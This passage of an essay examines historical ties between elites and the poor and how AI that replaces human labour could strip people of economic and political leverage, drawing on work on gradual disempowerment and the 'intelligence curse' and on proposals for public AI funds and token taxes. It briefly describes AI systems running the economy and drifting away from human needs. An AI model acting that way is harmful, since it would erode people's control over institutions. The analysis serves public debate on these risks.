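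Nazi Germany shows how much depends on such enforcement. It kept Bismarck's old-age insurance, but between January 1940 and August 1941 it gassed about 70,000 patients from asylums and nursing homes. The forms used to select them recorded what work each patient could do, and officials calculated how much food the state would save. Some relatives protested, and in August 1941 Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from the pulpit. Hitler stopped the gassings that month, but doctors went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. Moral conviction had some effect even under a dictatorship, but without elections or independent courts it could not protect people the state considered useless.

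Public opinion in modern Europe is kinder, but it also distinguishes between groups of people in need. Using a survey of 23 European countries, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot (2006) found that people almost everywhere were most concerned about the living conditions of the old, then the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and least of all immigrants. Usefulness cannot explain this order, since many unemployed people will work again and most pensioners will not. People seem to care more about those they cannot blame for needing help. Farmers in Sedaka made a similar distinction when they decided that a poor neighbour was idle.

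Public support for pensioners and disabled people is the best evidence that an obligation can outlast a person's usefulness. It reaches many millions of people and has lasted for generations, which no Highland chief's sense of duty did. But almost all of these people once worked, voted and paid taxes, or have relatives who do. The governments that kept supporting individuals they no longer needed still depended on the population those individuals came from.

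## What the history implies for economies run by AI

Even governments that supported people who would never work again needed most of the population to work, pay taxes or fight. Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could end this need. People might then lose much of what they have gained since the eighteenth century, in steps too small to provoke a revolt.

### Gradual disempowerment

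Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most general version of this argument. They begin with the economy, the state and culture, which give people roughly what they want. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government that starves its taxpayers runs out of money, whether or not anyone votes against it. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

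AI would remove firms' and states' dependence on people's work. A firm that leaves its work to AI can undercut one that pays people, and a state that insists on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals, so the dependence can end without anyone intending it. People would then also have less deliberate control over firms and states. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a boycott by people without wages costs a company almost nothing. Elections may continue, but a government loses less by ignoring voters or limiting their rights.

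Kulveit and colleagues apply this to what citizens now provide to the state. Governments tax earnings, so they gain from educating people and keeping them healthy. They would gain much less from this if most of their revenue came from the profits of AI companies. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and their families live among the people they would have to suppress. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. AI could take over all of this work, and might eventually write laws too complicated for most people to follow.

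Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would only shift the problem to the state. People would depend on the government for their living just when it no longer needed their taxes. At best, people might be richer than they are now but have little say in anything important. At worst, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford to live.

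The first half of the argument fits the history well. Sedaka's farmers stopped giving meals and advances within about three years of getting combines, and most Highland landlords met their obligations for little longer than their interests required. There is less evidence that people who lose their usefulness also lose their political power. The crofters gained votes and secure tenure decades after their landlords had stopped needing them. But they won these from a British state that still needed millions of workers and soldiers, so their success does not show what would happen if the state needed nobody.

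### The intelligence curse and the self-sufficient rich

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), writing that "powerful actors don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart." They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes and profits or can affect who holds power. AI that could do every job would remove the first reason, and AI-run policing could weaken the second.

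They compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its people's work. They think AI would be worse, because oil eventually runs out and needs workers to pump it. They suggest the curse would be taking hold if taxes on AI companies provided a share of government revenue similar to oil's in Norway, about 30 per cent, or Saudi Arabia, about 75 per cent. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue.

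In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho points out that even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and lived among them under customary obligations. Someone who owned enough robots could live without these people. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays taxes on the proceeds and hires cooks and gardeners with what is left. If it converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and kept its house, it would need neither customers nor servants, and there would be no sales or wages to tax.

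Carvalho expects power to be most concentrated if advanced AI stays so expensive that only a few companies can build it. Cheap AI would reduce those companies' power over everyone else, but it would not make human labour any more necessary. He presents all this as an unlikely but disastrous outcome and considers better ones possible.

### What oil states show

Some writers oversimplify the comparison with oil states. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), an argument for taxing AI, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Oman. In 1971, 159 of every 1,000 children there died young, but only 9 did by 2010, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). In Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, the figure fell only from 263 to 109.

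Oil money alone did not make Oman's rulers generous. Sultan Said began to receive it in the 1960s and spent very little on his people. In 1968 he allotted 75 per cent of the budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He thought schools bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then a regional revolt had grown into a Marxist movement that aimed to take over the whole country, and a second group was recruiting in the towns. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year.

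Eibl and Hertog tested this explanation on countries worldwide. In oil-rich states where an organised movement threatened to take over the national government, secondary-school enrolment over the next 15 years was about 15 percentage points higher than in similar states without such a threat. They found no consistent gain where rebels only wanted to break away, or where the government had no oil money to spend. This fits the English food riots, in which the authorities gave most to people who could cause trouble nearby.

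Threatened rulers may also keep funding welfare for a long time. Qaboos had defeated the rebels in Oman by 1976, but child deaths kept falling for decades. This counts against Drago and Laine's objection that a ruler who buys off a revolt can go back to repression later. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. The Gulf monarchies also mostly reserve their generous benefits for citizens, though foreigners do much of the work. The people the economy needs most therefore get the least, the opposite of what one would expect if rulers provided benefits only in return for useful labour.

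Norway shows that voters can keep a government with oil income from neglecting them. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, but the country was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with Congo, and a commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. The oil states do show that rulers with an independent income can neglect their people, and that rebels or voters have kept some rulers from doing so. AI might leave people with less power over their rulers, both as rebels and as voters.

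### The old ties under AI

Of the ties between elites and the poor, AI would most directly remove the need for labour, and much of the private help for workers in the cotton South and Sedaka seems to have depended on that need. If AI could do all the work, an employer would no longer have this reason to help even the best worker through a bad year.

Elites have less reason to fear disorder when they can easily protect themselves. The armed Volunteers of the 1790s made English magistrates less willing to bargain with crowds, but Volunteers might have to act against their neighbours, and some regular soldiers joined the rioters. Automated police would not sympathise with a crowd. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and then had less unrest. People still have to run these systems and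 make arrests, so the technology makes protest harder but not impossible.

Highland chiefs valued tenants who could fight, and modern states have often extended rights to people they wanted as soldiers. Even with huge numbers of drones, Russia and Ukraine have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers in their war. Fully autonomous weapons could end that need, and generals would have a strong incentive to adopt any that won battles.

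People do not have to be useful to vote, at least in law, and the vote is harder to take back than money. Black southerners did lose it, but they were a minority in the country, and taking the vote from nearly everyone would be much harder. A government could more easily let people keep voting but reduce what elections decide.

People care about their reputation mainly among their equals, so a few dozen very rich people could keep each other generous or excuse each other from giving. Today the heads of AI companies also have to care what the public thinks, because they need customers, staff and sites for their data centres. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) describes opposition to new data centres spreading across the United States, with both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, calling for a halt. People can still refuse permission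 to build, much as crowds once stopped grain carts, but they would lose much of this leverage once enough data centres were running.

Conscience is the one tie that could survive all these changes, but the history gives little reason to rely on it alone. In the potato famine, Highland tenants fared very differently under MacLeod of Dunvegan and the far richer Gordon of Cluny. If a few people owned most of the AI, millions of others could depend on the conscience of those owners, and later on that of their heirs.

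### Where the likeness fails

Displaced workers in the earlier cases could usually find work elsewhere. Cotton workers could move to northern cities, and men from Sedaka could take jobs on building sites. If AI could do almost any job anywhere, moving would not help. But job losses on this scale would also affect lawyers, officers and the relatives of politicians. Voters have been most generous about misfortunes they could imagine happening to themselves, such as old age, and losing work to AI would be one of them. Almost the whole electorate would want the same protection. Poor farm labourers never had such broad support, because most of their countrymen still had work.

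The cost of supporting people could also become very small relative to output. Giving every American $20,000 a year would cost about $6.8 trillion, or roughly 22 per cent of the country's output in 2025. If AI raised output tenfold and prices stayed the same, the same payments would take about 2 per cent. In the earlier model of an implicit contract, a fall this large in the cost of aid could make up for people's lost usefulness.

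But the Sutherland family cleared its valleys because sheep farmers would pay more for the land, not because its tenants were expensive to feed. People need land, energy and materials, and AI businesses could want them too. If a patron measures the cost of supporting people by what those resources could earn elsewhere, that cost might rise even in a very rich economy. The worst outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe could come about this way.

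Most people in rich countries also have legal rights that Highland tenants lacked, since courts protect their pensions, houses and shares. But this property is very unequally distributed. In 2025 the poorer half of American households owned only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, so secure property rights would protect many people's homes without giving them enough to live on.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that the patron might not be human. Companies and governments could let AI systems decide who gets a loan, a benefit or a visit from the police. Whether such systems looked after people would depend on how their makers built them and who could change them. An AI that only did what its owner wanted would be only as generous as the owner. One trained to refuse cruel orders might protect people better than some magistrates did, and it would not die and leave its position to less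 generous heirs, as a kind landlord might. But an AI would not depend on the same food, water and air as everyone else, as a human official does. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that each system could do its own job correctly while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people need.

### Why people might keep their share

One hopeful comparison is between humanity and the landed aristocracy. Landowners dominated most societies before the industrial revolution, then lost their political power over a century or two. Yet many stayed comfortable and some became richer, because industry created new wealth without taking theirs. People could similarly lose most of their influence to AI and still live very well as individuals.

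This happened to many English landowners, but their large estates and long control of Parliament protected them. French nobles in the 1790s and Russian nobles after 1917 did much worse. The comparison works best for people who already own a lot. Someone with no property and no saleable skill would be more like the landlord's redundant tenant than the landlord. It also matters that the new industrial class, both workers and manufacturers, earned its money by producing things, because AI would take over that source of income.

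Others think human labour will keep some of its value. *Work in the Age of AI*, a commentary by the Harvard student Charlie Covit, reports that speakers at a conference on the economy expected many future jobs to be in care and other services where people want human contact. A small share of a very large economy could pay for a lot of this work. If labour's share of income fell from 60 per cent to 6 per cent while output grew tenfold, the total paid to workers would stay the same.

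Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to fund schools. This claim is too strong for a country where parents vote. But nurses and carers can earn a living only if their patients or somebody else can pay them. If the owners of AI were the only people with money, many others might end up in personal service to them. These workers would have some leverage over an employer who liked having them around, as a planter liked his workers' deference, but they could easily lose it.

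The best case for optimism is that democracies will share the money from AI. The political economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Voters would also be asking for help when there was much more to share.

Business owners might support them, because companies need customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models an economy in which AI has replaced skilled workers and company owners control policy. People buy necessities first and add luxuries as they get richer. Suppose a worker earns 100 from manual work, and every good sells for 1 and costs 0.50 to make. The table shows what happens when the government taxes profits and gives the money to workers.

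| Tax on profits | Payment to each worker | Number of goods each worker can buy | Profit per item after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 20 | 120 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 33 | 133 | 0.25 |

The maker of the 120th good wants a tax of 33 per cent, because without it nobody could afford his product. The maker of the 80th good already sells to everyone, so he wants no tax. Saint-Paul finds that if companies lobby by offering politicians rewards, the makers of necessities win and there is no redistribution.

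Even the more generous result depends on workers earning something from manual labour. If they earned nothing, owners who sold only to them would at most get back the money they had paid in tax. Some firms would still gain while others lost, but owners as a group would have little reason to keep the arrangement. The need for customers therefore gives owners a reason to share wealth while people are partly redundant, but a much weaker one if people become completely redundant.

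### How much of this is true in 2026

Employers still need people for most jobs. AI systems do more and more skilled work from start to finish, particularly in software, but most working-age adults in rich countries have jobs, and governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages.

There are some early signs of displacement. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 working in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment among experienced workers held steady. Irwin and colleagues cite this study but describe the result as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment, which it did not measure. AI may be the reason for the fall, but higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could also have hurt beginners.

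Labour's share of income is harder to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues put it at a stable 60 per cent or so of American output for over a century, while Carvalho, using a different measure, cites research showing that it had fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. The official measure for businesses outside farming was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since that series began in 1947. But most of the decline came before 2020, so AI cannot have caused much of it.

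Forecasts of when AI could replace human workers vary widely, even among the same people. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, their date was 2116, though the two dates should be close. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so both dates may be too late. The commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* raised a different doubt, that the scenario requires AI to become good enough for every job and then somehow stop improving before it becomes dangerous in other ways.

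If the premise comes true, people will have the most leverage before it does. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how voting rights were extended suggests using that time to win lasting rights.

### Turning goodwill into claims

Several politicians have proposed giving the public a share in AI companies. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the biggest ones. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), the companies would hand over shares to a new public fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends and spend money on housing and other public needs. President Trump has also said he wants the public to get a cut of the boom, as Hembree (2026) notes in *Who Gets the AI Money?*

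*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) gives Sanders's estimate that the fund would hold $7 trillion, or about $20,600 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each would get roughly $820, which is too little to live on. The shares would presumably be worth far more if AI did most of the work, which makes them a sensible kind of insurance.

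Public ownership could also give the government a reason to protect AI companies. A government that owned half of OpenAI and Anthropic would lose money whenever it restricted them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the two companies may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), however, argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends".

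Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies already charge for them. With a 10 per cent tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. Cloud providers would check the token counts. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so that it did not discourage businesses from using AI. Each country would tax AI used within its borders, so a poor country with no AI companies would still receive some revenue.

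A token tax might replace some lost income tax, but it would be a weak basis for supporting everyone. Paying each American $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion. A 10 per cent tax would need $41 trillion in taxable sales to raise that much, which is more than the country's output in 2025. People who ran AI on their own machines would be hard to tax, as would Carvalho's self-sufficient family.

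Alaska has the longest experience of paying people from shared wealth. It has sent residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Until 2016 a formula set the amount. Then the state ran short of money and legislators began choosing the amount themselves, though the formula is still in the law, as the Juneau Empire explains. The fund also pays for more than half of the state's operations in an ordinary year, so the dividend competes with schools and health care for money.

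Alaskans still remember the formula. The Juneau Independent reported that during one budget debate, a legislator who wanted to pay the full amount called it "the people's money". A crowd in 1766 might have talked about a customary price in much the same way. Elections also seem to help, as legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. Residents got $1,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and $1,200 in 2026, an election year (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The 2026 payment included $200 for energy costs.

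Private promises are easier to withdraw. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge is large, but it gives poor people no claim on the money and no say in who receives it. In 2019 OpenAI promised to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the charity that controlled the company. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the charity about 26 per cent of the company instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were able to bargain over the terms because charity law gave them a say.

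| Arrangement | Position in late 2026 | Who could end or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's public fund | A bill, not law | A later Congress |
| Byrne's National AI Dividend Fund for Britain | One MP's proposal | A later Parliament |
| Token tax | An academic proposal | Any government that adopted it |
| Alaska's dividend | In operation since 1982 | State legislators, every year |
| Pledge by Anthropic's founders | A promise | The founders |

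Governments could instead give each person their own shares, which a later legislature would find harder to take back. But people who need money may sell them cheaply. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many soon sold their vouchers for very little. A rule against selling would prevent this, but owners would then depend on the state to keep the rule and on the companies to keep paying dividends.
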